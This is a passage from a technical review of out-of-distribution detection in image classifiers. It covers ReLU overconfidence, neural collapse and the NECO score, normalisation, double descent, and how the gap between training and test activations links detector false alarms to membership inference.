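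None of these experiments tracks an OOD detector through training. They make it more plausible that overtraining contributed to the missed outliers that Henriksson and colleagues saw at late epochs, because a detector can tell easy ID images from outliers only if those images keep their high ranks. Settling the question would require repeating the second experiment with OOD images in place of the classifier's mistakes.

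### High confidence far from the training data

Some overconfidence has nothing to do with how long a network trained. Hein and colleagues proved this for networks built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. The proof has three steps:

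1. Take almost any input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. Since there are finitely many regions, $\alpha x$ eventually enters one that it never leaves.
2. Within that region, each logit is $\alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. The class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ pulls ahead of every other class in proportion to $\alpha$.
3. Its lead grows without limit, so its confidence approaches 1.

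The proof requires only that no two classes have the same $v_k$ in a region, which is almost always true. It does not depend on how the network was trained, so even a network that generalises perfectly has this weakness. Temperature scaling cannot remove it, because dividing the logits by $T$ only increases the $\alpha$ needed to bring confidence equally close to 1.

The theorem is less alarming for image classifiers because, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, pixel values have a maximum and cannot increase indefinitely. They scaled up random noise until each network reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images, but when the researchers forced them back into the valid range, the networks still had more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7%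 of them. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) later proved that adding a suitably designed extra class prevents arbitrarily high confidence, and that in ReLU networks this class dominates the original ones far from the data.

Hein and colleagues' remedy is to train the network to give noise images equal probabilities for all classes. A stronger version searches the neighbourhood of each noise image for the variant with the highest confidence and trains on that. For the CIFAR-10 network, the stronger version cut average confidence on house numbers from 0.80 to 0.26, raised AUROC from 85.0% to 98.1%, and slightly lowered classification error. Training on noise evidently helps little with unfamiliar objects in ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the training data, average confidence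 stayed at 0.76 and AUROC went from 85.6% to 85.2%.

Training on real outliers can also improve detection only for the kind of outlier used in training. Lee and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to give uncertain predictions on house numbers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, the share of house numbers it rejected rose from 13.7% to 99.8%. For Tiny ImageNet, which was not used in training, the share fell from 13.6% to 9.9%. They got better results on unseen outliers by also training a second network to generate images at the edge of the training distribution. That raised the rejection rate for scene photographs from 14.0% to 39.1%, but the detector still accepted most of them.

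### Doubt between known classes

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to using confidence for OOD detection. A classifier's confidence reflects how sure it is about which known class to choose, not whether the input belongs to any of them. A network trained to tell cars from trucks may confidently label a dog as a truck if the features that separate trucks from cars also appear in the dog. The network had no reason to learn anything about dogs, and this would be true even if it had not overfitted.

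A network can be unsure how to label an ID image and confident in its label for an OOD image. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a good network should be unsure which label to choose, although the image is plainly ID. When Li and colleagues used only these photographs as the ID set, logit-based scores separated them from a set of unfamiliar objects with an AUROC of only about 60%. Networks were also as confident about photographs of striped textures as about ordinary ImageNet images, and detection was close to chance. Across 14 networks, the detectors based on confidence, the maximum logit, energy and entropy accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average when they accepted 95% of ID images.

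Li and colleagues conclude that the whole approach is misconceived and that no adjustment can fix it, which is a stronger conclusion than their evidence requires. They accept that existing methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks and that extensive pretraining generally helps. Confidence can be a useful indicator of unfamiliarity without measuring it directly, just as a temperature reading can help spot infections. But they are right that a classifier need not be less confident on an unfamiliar input, and the striped textures show that failures also occur outside contrived cases.

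They also tested a "none of these" class, trained on outliers. A network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its outliers. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but was poor at rejecting hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

The objection means that a detector's high error rate is not enough to show that overfitting is to blame. The same errors may have occurred before the network overfitted, so the comparison has to be with an earlier checkpoint or a better-regularised network. Reducing overfitting may not improve detection either. Li and colleagues fitted a Bayesian final layer, which represents uncertainty about the weights, to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. Adding training data, which would normally reduce overfitting, made OOD detection worse because it removed the extra uncertainty about the weights that had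 helped to flag unfamiliar images.

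## Neural collapse: the case for fitting the training data completely

After a network has fitted its training data, further training keeps raising its confidence and changing its penultimate-layer activations. Papyan and colleagues found that in this terminal phase, the activations of each class contract towards a single point, and the points for different classes spread out evenly. If OOD inputs end up far from all these points, training well past zero error, which many people would call overfitting, would improve a detector.

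### The four properties

Let $z_{i,k}$ be the penultimate activations for the $i$-th training image of class $k$, $\mu_k$ the mean for that class, and $\mu_G$ the mean over all $K$ classes. Two covariance matrices describe how the activations vary within classes and between them:

$$\Sigma_W = \underset{i,k}{\text{average}}\;(z_{i,k}-\mu_k)(z_{i,k}-\mu_k)^\top \qquad \Sigma_B = \underset{k}{\text{average}}\;(\mu_k-\mu_G)(\mu_k-\mu_G)^\top$$

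The covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis score is an estimate of $\Sigma_W$. As training continues, Papyan and colleagues observed four tendencies:

- **Variability collapse (NC1).** Images of the same class get nearly the same activations, so $\Sigma_W$ approaches zero.
- **Even spacing (NC2).** Measured from $\mu_G$, the class means become equally long, and every pair forms the same angle. The cosine of that angle approaches $-1/(K-1)$, the widest that $K$ vectors can all manage at once. Three classes form a triangle with 120° between them, and ten classes are about 96° apart. The mathematical name for this arrangement is a simplex equiangular tight frame.
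- **Self-duality (NC3).** Each class's row of the final weight matrix $W$ lines up with that class's mean, measured from $\mu_G$.
- **Nearest class centre (NC4).** The network picks whichever class has the closest mean.

Researchers usually measure the first property with a ratio:

$$\text{NC1} = \frac{1}{K}\,\text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

The dagger marks a pseudoinverse, which replaces the ordinary inverse because $K$ class means differ in at most $K-1$ directions. If two classes have means of +1 and −1 on a single activation, then $\Sigma_B = 1$, and a variance of 0.25 within each class gives an NC1 of 0.125. If further training cuts the variance to 0.01, NC1 falls to 0.005. Doubling every activation would not change NC1.

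NC1 measures variation within a class only in the directions that separate the class means. It could be close to zero while cat images still differed in other directions, which matters for detectors that use those directions. Papyan and colleagues also measured only training images, without the random crops and flips that make a training set harder to fit. The argument for collapse holds only if variation within each class also shrinks for new ID images.

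### Why collapse could help a detector

The argument runs as follows.

1. Ten class means span only nine dimensions, while the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18 has 512. The other 503 play no part in telling the classes apart.
2. Within the nine dimensions, the collapsed training images fill ten small regions and leave the rest empty.
3. The training loss pulls training images into those regions but never acts on OOD images. An OOD image probably has some of the features of several classes and lacks others, so it may land between the regions or outside the nine dimensions altogether.
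4. A detector that measures distance to the class means can then draw a tight boundary around each one. Energy can benefit too, because activations that point away from the class means tend to produce smaller logits.

The third step is by far the weakest. A network that has learned to ignore every difference between one cat and another may also ignore the differences between a cat and a fox, and nothing in its training discourages this. Van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed in 2020 that detectors often fail because the network maps different images to the same point in feature space. They called this problem feature collapse, and despite the similar name, it leads to the opposite prediction from neural collapse. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* reports feature collapse in networks trained with logit normalisation, and adds a loss term based on feature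 distances that improves a wide range of detectors. This may not be the same contraction that Papyan and colleagues measured, but it is a reason not to assume that tighter features are always better.

Tighter clusters also do not improve detection by themselves. If $\Sigma_W$ shrank by a factor of 100 and nothing else changed, every Mahalanobis score would become 100 times larger and AUROC would stay the same. Detection improves only if, relative to $\Sigma_W$, new ID images move closer to their class means than OOD images do.

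### Orthogonality and the NECO score

Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, proposed a fifth property that concerns OOD inputs directly. If $\mu_{\text{OOD}}$ is the average activation vector of an OOD dataset, it becomes orthogonal to every class mean as training proceeds:

$$\frac{\mu_k \cdot \mu_{\text{OOD}}}{\|\mu_k\|\,\|\mu_{\text{OOD}}\|} \to 0 \quad \text{for every class } k$$

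They trained a ResNet-18 for 350 epochs and a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches, for 6,000 steps. They used CIFAR-10 as the training set for both and CIFAR-100 and SVHN as the OOD sets. At regular intervals they averaged the absolute value of this cosine over the ten classes, and the average converged towards zero for both networks.

However, the average OOD vector can be orthogonal to every class mean even when each OOD image lies very close to a class. Suppose three classes form a triangle centered on the origin, and an OOD dataset's images divide equally among the three clusters, each with the same tiny shift out of the plane. The three positions cancel in the average, leaving a vector that points straight out of the plane. This can't happen in a standard ResNet-18. Its penultimate activations are never negative, so the average dot product with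 a class mean can be near zero only if nearly all the individual dot products are small. A vision transformer's activations can be negative, so the measurement is less informative for that model.

The NECO detector scores single images. It finds the directions in which the training activations vary most (their principal components), keeps the first $d$, and computes how much of a new image's activation vector lies along them:

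$$S_{\text{NECO}}(x) = \frac{\|Pz\|}{\|z\|}$$

where $P$ projects onto the $d$ directions. A vector of length 5 with a component of length 4.9 inside that subspace scores 0.98. One with a component of length 3 inside and 4 outside also has length 5, but it scores 0.6. Stretching all the activations by the same factor leaves the score alone, so NECO isn't affected by activations that merely grow during long training.

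In a fully collapsed network, the rows of $W$ lie in the subspace of the class means. Any component of an activation vector outside that subspace has no effect on the logits, so confidence and energy cannot detect it. NECO can, and so can ViM, an earlier detector that uses the size of the component outside the main directions. But NECO ignores where in the subspace an image's activation vector falls, so a vector halfway between the cat mean and the dog mean can score as high as that of a typical cat.

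### Bringing collapse forward with normalisation

If collapse is what matters, there should be faster ways to reach it than training for hundreds of extra epochs. *Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Haas et al., 2022) uses one added line of code to rescale each penultimate activation vector to length 1 before the final layer. The network can then separate classes only by angle, so the classes become evenly spaced sooner. The detector fits a Gaussian to each class's training activations and scores a new image by its probability density under the mixture. For each row below, Haas and colleagues trained 15 networks on CIFAR-10 from different starting points. The figures are mean AUROC, with the worst of the 15 networks in brackets.

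| Network and training | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 60 epochs | 91.2% (84.8%) | 82.4% (79.6%) | 84.1% (80.9%) | 89.8% |
| ResNet-18, 350 epochs | 91.5% (87.7%) | 87.5% (86.1%) | 89.4% (88.1%) | 93.5% |
| ResNet-18, normalised, 60 epochs | 93.8% (92.4%) | 88.1% (87.8%) | 90.4% (89.8%) | 92.7% |
| ResNet-50, 100 epochs | 94.4% (86.9%) | 83.7% (79.4%) | 88.0% (85.2%) | 91.6% |
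| ResNet-50, 350 epochs | 95.5% (90.3%) | 87.1% (81.7%) | 89.4% (88.1%) | 93.9% |
| ResNet-50, normalised, 100 epochs | 94.5% (92.7%) | 89.4% (89.2%) | 91.5% (91.2%) | 94.1% |

Without normalisation, ResNet-18s trained for 350 epochs beat those trained for 60 at out-of-distribution detection by about 5 points on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, but barely differed from them on SVHN. The longer-trained models were also 3.7 points more accurate, so it's hard to say whether neural collapse improved detection or the shorter runs had simply not finished learning.

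Normalised networks did as well as or better than networks trained for 350 epochs, in a fraction of the time, except that the ResNet-50s scored a point lower on SVHN. Normalisation also raised the worst result in all six comparisons. This is arguably more valuable than the improvement in the averages, because an engineer usually trains one network without knowing whether its random starting weights were lucky. After 60 epochs, NC1 was 0.17 for the normalised ResNet-18s and 2.69 for those without normalisation.

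These results support collapse more than overtraining. The normalised networks reached strong collapse after 60 epochs, so any benefit from collapse doesn't require a long terminal phase.

### Cause or accompaniment

Haas and colleagues recorded collapse and AUROC on SVHN every tenth epoch for the 15 unnormalised ResNet-18s, over all 350 epochs of training. The correlation between AUROC and their measure of even spacing was −0.894, negative because the measure falls as the class means become more evenly spaced. But almost any two quantities that improve steadily during training would correlate. Between epochs 150 and 350, the part of training that matters most for the argument, there was no correlation. Collapse continued and AUROC sometimes fell, although the gap between the worst networks and the rest seemed to narrow.

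They then tried to isolate the effect of collapse. They trained the same 15 networks from epoch 50 for another 20 epochs in two ways. The control group kept the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The other group switched to the sum of the collapse measures, excluding the nearest-centre measure, which has no usable gradient. After two epochs, average AUROC had risen by 3.8 points under the collapse loss and 0.8 points under the ordinary loss. The control group's average gain never exceeded 1.7 points during the 20 epochs.

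This is the best evidence that collapse can improve detection. The comparison is imperfect because the collapse group trained on batches of 2,048 images and the other runs used 1,024. The results also don't support collapsing a network as far as possible. Nearly all the networks trained on the collapse loss had passed their best performance after about seven epochs, and no measure of collapse, individually or combined, tracked AUROC directly. Haas and colleagues conclude that collapse affects detection by a mechanism they can't yet identify, and don't claim it is the only one.

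Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023) suggest a different explanation for the success of normalisation in their later paper, *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*. They argue that it helps partly because it frees the lengths of the activation vectors from the constraints of collapse. In an ordinary collapsed network, all the training vectors of a class have nearly the same length. With normalisation, the loss depends only on direction, so the length before rescaling can vary from image to image and may indicate how familiar the image is. The version published in 2024 demonstrates the method on five architectures and three ID datasets, but claims good results only for some OOD datasets.

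### Collapse in different layers

Collapse also occurs in earlier layers, to varying degrees. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, measured it in the layers of a VGG17 network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, and compared how useful each layer was for OOD detection and for transfer. They tested transfer by training a new classifier on the layer's activations to recognise classes the network had never seen. Over four OOD datasets, layers with stronger collapse had lower detection error (a correlation of 0.77) and worse transfer (−0.60).

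Neural collapse hurts transfer because a network trained to give every dog the same activations has lost what distinguishes a spaniel from a terrier, and a new classifier can't recover it. The detection result is harder to interpret. All the layers belong to one network, and a late layer differs from an early one in much more than its degree of collapse. For example, it is closer to the output and responds to whole objects more than to edges and textures. We therefore can't infer from the correlation what happens to a given layer when training continues for another 200 epochs.

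Harun and colleagues didn't rely on the correlation alone. They built a network in two stages, with an encoder followed by a projector and the final classifier. The projector has fixed weights in the evenly spaced arrangement, which encourages collapse at that stage. In the encoder, they discourage collapse by adding a penalty to the loss:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log\, \min_{i \neq n} \left\|\bar{z}_n - \bar{z}_i\right\|$$

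Here $\bar{z}_n$ is the encoder's output for the $n$-th of $N$ images in a batch, rescaled to length 1. The penalty becomes very large when any two images have almost identical activations, so the encoder has to keep them apart. Energy-based detection uses the whole network, while transfer uses only the encoder. They report that this design does well at both tasks, as one would expect if collapse helps detection and hurts transfer. The arrangement is built into the projector from the start, so this is another way to get a collapsed layer without overtraining.

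Results with label smoothing suggest that stronger collapse does not reliably improve detection. Harun and colleagues cite earlier findings that label smoothing intensifies collapse compared with ordinary cross-entropy. Yet it harmed failure prediction the most in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, and the TorchVision 2 recipe, which includes it, did badly at OOD detection in Krumpl and colleagues' comparison. Neither Zhu's nor Krumpl's study isolated collapse as the cause.

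### Larger networks and double descent

A network can also fit its training data completely because it is large. In double descent, test error rises near the size at which a network can only just fit the data, then falls as the network grows further. *Double Descent Meets Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ben Ammar, Brellmann and colleagues, 2024) uses theory and experiments to examine whether detection gets worse and recovers in the same way.

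Their theory covers a classifier with two classes and Gaussian inputs. It fits a linear function to $n$ noisy training examples by least squares, using $p$ of the available input values. An ideal classifier for detection would be confident on ID inputs and output 0.5 on OOD inputs. The OOD risk is the expected squared difference from that ideal, added up over both kinds of input. Let $u$ be the squared length of the ideal classifier's weights on the inputs left out, $v$ the same for the inputs used, and $\sigma^2$ the noise. The theorem bounds the expected risk above and below by constant multiples of

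$$c(n,p) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p}{n-p-1}\,(u+\sigma^2) + u & p \le n-2 \\[2ex] \infty & n-1 \le p \le n+1 \\[1ex] \left(1-\dfrac{n}{p}\right)v + \dfrac{n}{p-n-1}\,(u+\sigma^2) + u & p \ge n+2 \end{cases}$$

With 100 training examples, the number multiplying $u+\sigma^2$ is about 1 at $p=50$, 10 at $p=90$ and 98 at $p=98$. Past the peak, it falls from 100 at $p=102$ to 11 at $p=110$ and about 1 at $p=200$. Near the peak, the classifier has just enough freedom to fit the noise exactly, but only with very large weights. Well past it, many exact fits exist, and the method returns the one with the smallest weights. The formula doesn't show whether a very large model beats a small one, because using more inputs reduces $u$ but increases the term in $v$, as the data no longer determine all the weights.

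The OOD risk can't literally become infinite. The classifier's outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the risk can't exceed 2, and the constant in the lower bound can't hold once the weights become very large. The formula is better read as describing the error in the logits, which can grow without limit. OOD risk also differs from AUROC, since a network that gave every ID input 0.7 and every OOD input 0.6 would have a perfect AUROC but a mediocre risk. The theory therefore makes a peak plausible, but experiments have to show whether detectors get worse there.

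Ben Ammar and colleagues trained a small convolutional network (CNN), a ResNet-18, a ViT and a Swin transformer, varying the layer width from 1 to 128 and keeping the depth fixed. They randomly changed 20% of the training labels, which makes double descent easier to see, and trained the convolutional networks for 4,000 epochs. They averaged each result over five runs.

All four architectures showed double descent in detection when the scores used logits, alone or combined with activations. As width increased, detection improved, got worse near the threshold, and then improved again to some extent. The width at which detection was worst varied a little between detectors and OOD datasets. Some detectors that use only activations did not show this pattern. An ordinary ResNet-18, with a width of 64, is already past the threshold in this setup, so people who use standard networks may seldom encounter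 the dip.

The recovery was not always complete. This table compares AUROC at the best point below the threshold with AUROC at the greatest width, for networks trained on CIFAR-10. SUN is a collection of scene photographs.

| Network | OOD set | Confidence | Energy | NECO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | SUN | 76.1% → 75.1% | 68.1% → 59.7% | 70.4% → 64.2% |
| | CIFAR-100 | 74.3% → 72.7% | 70.8% → 70.2% | 72.4% → 70.2% |
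| ResNet-18 | SUN | 71.2% → 75.8% | 69.1% → 72.5% | 70.4% → 75.6% |
| | CIFAR-100 | 71.2% → 75.4% | 67.6% → 73.6% | 69.9% → 75.3% |
| Swin | SUN | 58.8% → 67.9% | 60.1% → 70.8% | 64.3% → 73.3% |
| | CIFAR-100 | 61.9% → 65.4% | 55.5% → 66.9% | 62.6% → 68.1% |
| ViT | SUN | 66.3% → 64.9% | 64.8% → 70.5% | 67.6% → 75.9% |
| | CIFAR-100 | 65.2% → 63.0% | 63.1% → 66.8% | 66.3% → 67.4% |

Greater width improved detection for the ResNet-18 and the Swin transformer with every detector in the table. It mostly worsened detection for the CNN, even though the CNN's accuracy hardly changed. The maximum logit's AUROC on SUN fell from 73.0% to 60.1%, and that of energy combined with ReAct fell to 47.5%, which is worse than chance. The ViT became about 11% less accurate at full width, but its detection improved with every detector except confidence.

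Ben Ammar and colleagues attribute the difference to neural collapse. They divided NC1 for the small network by NC1 for the large one, so a ratio above 1 means the large network had collapsed more. The ratio was 0.88 for the CNN, 1.96 for the ResNet-18, 1.70 for Swin and 2.32 for the ViT. It correctly identifies the CNN as the exception, and it is a better predictor than accuracy for the ViT. But the rule comes from only four architectures, and the ViT's confidence scores don't follow it. The size of the ratio also doesn't reliably predict the size of the gain, since the ViT had the largest ratio but gained only about half as much as Swin with energy on SUN.

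The ResNet-18 is the most encouraging result for complete fitting. At full width it could memorise thousands of false labels, and it was still a better basis for detection than a network too small to do so. However, the comparison between widths doesn't show that memorising those labels helped, because the same wide network might have been better still if training had stopped before it fitted them.

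### OOD classes close to the training classes

The geometric argument is most convincing for inputs that have little in common with the training classes. CIFAR-100 includes foxes, wolves and pickup trucks, and a network trained on CIFAR-10 has learned to respond to fur, ears, wheels and windscreens. A photograph of a wolf should produce activations largely in the directions the network uses for dogs. Those activations would not be orthogonal to the class means and might fall inside the dog cluster.

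The figures from Ben Ammar and colleagues fit this expectation. At full width, NECO's advantage over energy was smaller on CIFAR-100 than on SUN for all four architectures:

| Network | NECO minus energy, SUN | NECO minus energy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 4.5 points | −0.1 points |
| ResNet-18 | 3.1 points | 1.7 points |
| Swin | 2.5 points | 1.2 points |
| ViT | 5.4 points | 0.6 points |

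Normalisation held up better on similar classes. On CIFAR-100, the normalised networks of Haas and colleagues beat networks trained ordinarily for 350 epochs by 0.6 points with ResNet-18 and 2.3 points with ResNet-50. But their experiment with the collapse loss used only SVHN, whose house numbers look nothing like animals or vehicles. Repeating it with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set would show whether collapse itself helps with similar classes or normalisation helps there for some other reason.

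## The gap between activations on training data and on new data

Neural collapse can help a detector only if the activations of new in-distribution images move closer to their class means along with those of the training images. If only the training activations do, a detector fitted to them starts to reject ordinary new inputs.

### A network that works as a lookup table

A network could store all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. If an input exactly matched a stored image, the network would produce a fixed activation vector for that image's class. For any other input, it would produce a vector of zeros. Its training accuracy would be 100%, and its training activations would be perfectly collapsed.

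A detector fitted to those activations accepts only the ten class vectors, so it accepts every training image and rejects every new photograph of a cat, along with every X-ray. It tests whether an input belongs to the training set, but the engineer wanted to test whether the input comes from the training distribution. New cat photographs and X-rays get identical scores, so the AUROC is 0.5 and no threshold can separate them. If the engineer compared X-rays with training images instead, the AUROC would be 1.

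*Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks* (2024) proves that the output of some small trained networks has a fixed size on training points and is much smaller on fresh points from the same distribution. This happens because the output is a weighted sum of the input's inner products with the training points, and a training point has a large inner product with itself. The proof requires fresh points to be nearly orthogonal to all the training points, which poorly describes photographs of similar objects.

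### Membership inference

A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a particular example was in a network's training data. Such attacks threaten privacy because membership in a clinic's dataset, for example, could reveal a diagnosis. The simplest attacks compute a score for the example, such as its loss or the entropy of its softmax probabilities, and compare it with a threshold. An OOD detector also compares a score with a threshold, but is used to identify inputs from outside the training distribution.

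Suppose a detector's threshold rejects 5% of training images and a share $q$ of new ID images. An attacker could use the same score and threshold and call every accepted image a member. The attacker's advantage is the share of members identified minus the share of non-members wrongly called members:

$$\text{advantage} = 0.95 - (1-q) = q - 0.05$$

So if we know the best advantage any threshold on a score can achieve, we also know the highest false-alarm rate a training-based threshold on that score could produce.

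In *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025) trained a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 to 99.97% training accuracy and 87.91% test accuracy. As the network overfitted, its logits for training images and new images became more different, but the two groups separated only partly. A membership inference attack reached an AUROC of 60.27% and an advantage of 22 points, so a threshold on the attack's score that rejected 5% of training images would reject at most 27% of new ones.

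In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue that average success is the wrong measure because it does not show whether an attack can identify any member with confidence. They count the members an attack finds while misclassifying at most 0.1% of non-members. Their attack compares the network's performance on an example with that of other networks, some trained with that example and some without it. This comparison resembles Feldman's memorisation score.

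Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026), in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, ran that attack on a ResNet-18 at six points in its training on 30,000 CIFAR images:

| Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Members identified |
|---|---|---|
| 75.9% | 67.4% | 0.10% |
| 86.0% | 68.3% | 0.16% |
| 93.6% | 72.3% | 4.60% |
| 97.4% | 73.2% | 8.31% |
| 99.8% | 75.7% | 14.63% |
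| 100% | 76.8% | 18.28% |

Guessing would identify 0.1% of the training images. The network's test accuracy kept rising while its behaviour on training and new images diverged, so rising test accuracy doesn't show that the gap is closing. Data augmentation greatly reduced the share of training images that could be identified, from 19.56% without it to 0.18% with several techniques combined. The network trained with the combined techniques had a test accuracy of 89.15%. The gap affects a detector less than these figures suggest, because a detector has no reference networks to compare each image against.

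Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, are much more sceptical. They gave the attacker the network's late-layer activations and, for up to 80% of the images, told it whether each had been used in training. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, the attack was right only 53.9% of the time on a balanced set, against 50% for guessing. The highest figure was 64.8%, for a CIFAR-100 DenseNet. Part of the signal came from classification mistakes, which are more common on new images. Among correctly classified images, the ResNet's average confidence was 99.1% on training images and 98.0% on new ones.

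False alarms come from the tail of the distribution, however, and distributions with similar averages can have very different tails. Among images that the CIFAR-100 DenseNet classified correctly, the standard deviation of confidence was 0.5 points for training images and 13.1 points for new ones.

*Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023) shows another difference from the lookup table. A simple attack based on confidence or loss separated training images well from OOD images but poorly from new ID images. A lookup table would treat new ID images and OOD images alike. Real networks seem to put new ID images between the training images and the OOD images, usually closer to the training images.

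### Collapse on the training set only

In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran looked for this gap in image classifiers. They trained several architectures on five image datasets, without data augmentation, until the training loss was almost zero. They then divided the variance of the activations within classes by the variance between class means, separately for training and test images.

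For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the ratio fell towards zero on the training images but not on the test images. Test activations did not collapse in any combination of network and dataset. On CIFAR-10 they also did not meet a looser requirement, that the activations for each test image be close to one of ten points, even if that point belonged to the wrong class.

The gap may be wider for a detector than this measurement suggests. Hui and colleagues measured the distance from each test image to the test mean of its class, but a detector measures the distance to the training mean. The average squared distance from a set of points is smallest when measured to their own mean, so any shift between the two means increases the detector's average squared distance.

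They also varied the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000. With fewer images, the training activations collapsed more and the test activations less, so stronger collapse on the training set accompanied worse generalisation. They acknowledge that this result depends on when training stops, because they would expect the activations on every training set to collapse completely with unlimited training. They warn against treating scattered test activations as the cause of poor accuracy, because a network that classifies badly would have scattered activations anyway. They did not test any OOD detectors.

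Two other results suggest that tightening the training clusters can be counterproductive. Khalil and colleagues tried label smoothing, which intensifies collapse, on a dataset of shopping records and found that it made members easier to identify. The attack's AUROC rose from 57.3% to 59.4%, although test accuracy also rose. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that CenterLoss, a penalty that forces features into compact clusters, harms OOD detection. This could be because the penalty compacts training images more than new ones, or because it removes features that would have distinguished the outliers.

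### A small gap in many dimensions

Suppose an engineer fits a Gaussian to training activations with a standard deviation of 1 and sets the threshold to reject 5% of the training images. Suppose also that activations on new in-distribution images have the same mean but a standard deviation of 1.2.

In one dimension, the detector rejects anything more than 1.96 from the mean. The new images have a standard deviation of 1.2, so this cutoff is only 1.96/1.2 = 1.63 of their standard deviations from the mean, and the false-alarm rate doubles from 5% to about 10%.

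In 100 independent dimensions, the squared distance is a sum of 100 squares. It averages 100 for training images, and 5% of them exceed 124.3. For new images the average is 144, which is already past the threshold. The share rejected is

$$P\left(\chi^2_{100} > \frac{124.3}{1.2^2}\right) \approx 0.83$$

The excess in each dimension is small, but it always has the same sign, so it accumulates while the random variation largely averages out.

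A false-alarm rate of 83% would give a membership attacker an advantage of 78 points, far more than Khalil and colleagues or Rezaei and Liu found. Real activations are correlated, so several hundred of them provide less evidence than the same number of independent activations would. The attacks may also have missed part of the gap, because none of them used a Mahalanobis distance.

### Four detectors that depend on training activations

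The standard way to compute the Mahalanobis score is still to take both the class means and the covariance matrix from training activations. *TrustMix* (2026) obtains these statistics from one pass over the training set, or over a small fraction of it when the set is large. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) also defines the score with training features. If the standard deviation of the training activations in some direction shrinks to a tenth of its size, a given deviation in that direction adds a hundred times more to the squared distance. New ID images whose activations have not contracted then get much larger distances than any training image.

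OpenMax has a similar weakness because it fits its Weibull tails to training images. If the training cats lie at distances of up to 3 from their class mean, and a new cat lies at 5 because the network is less sure of it, OpenMax treats the new cat as an extreme case and may reject it as "unknown". Henriksson and colleagues refitted OpenMax at each checkpoint, which updates the tails as the network changes but still bases them only on training images. Even so, OpenMax ranked images about as well as confidence did on Tiny ImageNet in both of their studies.

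In nearest-neighbour detection, a training image's closest stored neighbour is itself, at distance zero, so anyone who sets the threshold from training images has to exclude that match. Even then, the threshold is again too strict, because a training image whose activations have collapsed into a tight cluster has thousands of stored neighbours very close to it, while a new image slightly outside the cluster has none as close. However, the detector does not invert a covariance matrix, so it does not magnify deviations in directions where the training activations hardly vary.

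An activation-range monitor records the lowest and highest value of each unit over the training images, and raises an alarm if a new input falls outside any of these ranges. It produces false alarms even without overfitting. If a new image and 5,000 training images come from the same distribution, the new image has a 2/5,001 chance of falling outside the range of any given unit. With 500 independent units, about 18% of new images fall outside at least one range. If the activations are Gaussian and their standard deviation on new images is 1.2 times that on training images, this rises to about three-quarters. An engineer could allow a few units to be out of range, but would need new in-distribution images to decide how many.

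### Estimation error without overfitting

The range monitor's 18% has nothing to do with what the network learned, and the Mahalanobis score can also differ between training and new data for reasons unrelated to the network. Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, showed this without using a network. They drew training and test points from the same Gaussian distribution, fitted a Gaussian to the training points, and found that the test points lay further from the fitted Gaussian than the training points did.

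Any finite sample happens to vary too little in some directions. The inverse covariance matrix gives those directions extra weight, and new points do not share the sample's luck. For $n$ training points in $d$ dimensions, a standard result for Gaussian data gives the size of the effect:

$$\frac{\text{average squared distance, new points}}{\text{average squared distance, training points}} = \frac{n+1}{n-d-2}$$

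ResNet-101 has about 2,000 features ($d$) and CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class ($n$), so the ratio is about 1.67, equivalent to a standard deviation 1.29 times larger in every dimension. A threshold that rejected 5% of the training points would reject practically all new ones. With 50,000 training points the ratio is only 1.04, but the threshold would still reject nearly 40% of new points, because the small excess in each of the 2,000 dimensions adds up.

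Estimation error can also reduce the separation between ID and OOD inputs, though the size of the effect varies. Maciejewski and colleagues created outliers by shifting some points by 8 units, then compared them with new ID points. Their test statistic for the difference was 39 with 5,000 training points and 154 with 50,000. Much of that increase occurs because such a statistic grows with the number of points compared. If each group contained as many points as the training set and the distances were roughly normal, the two values correspond to AUROCs of about 71% and 75%.

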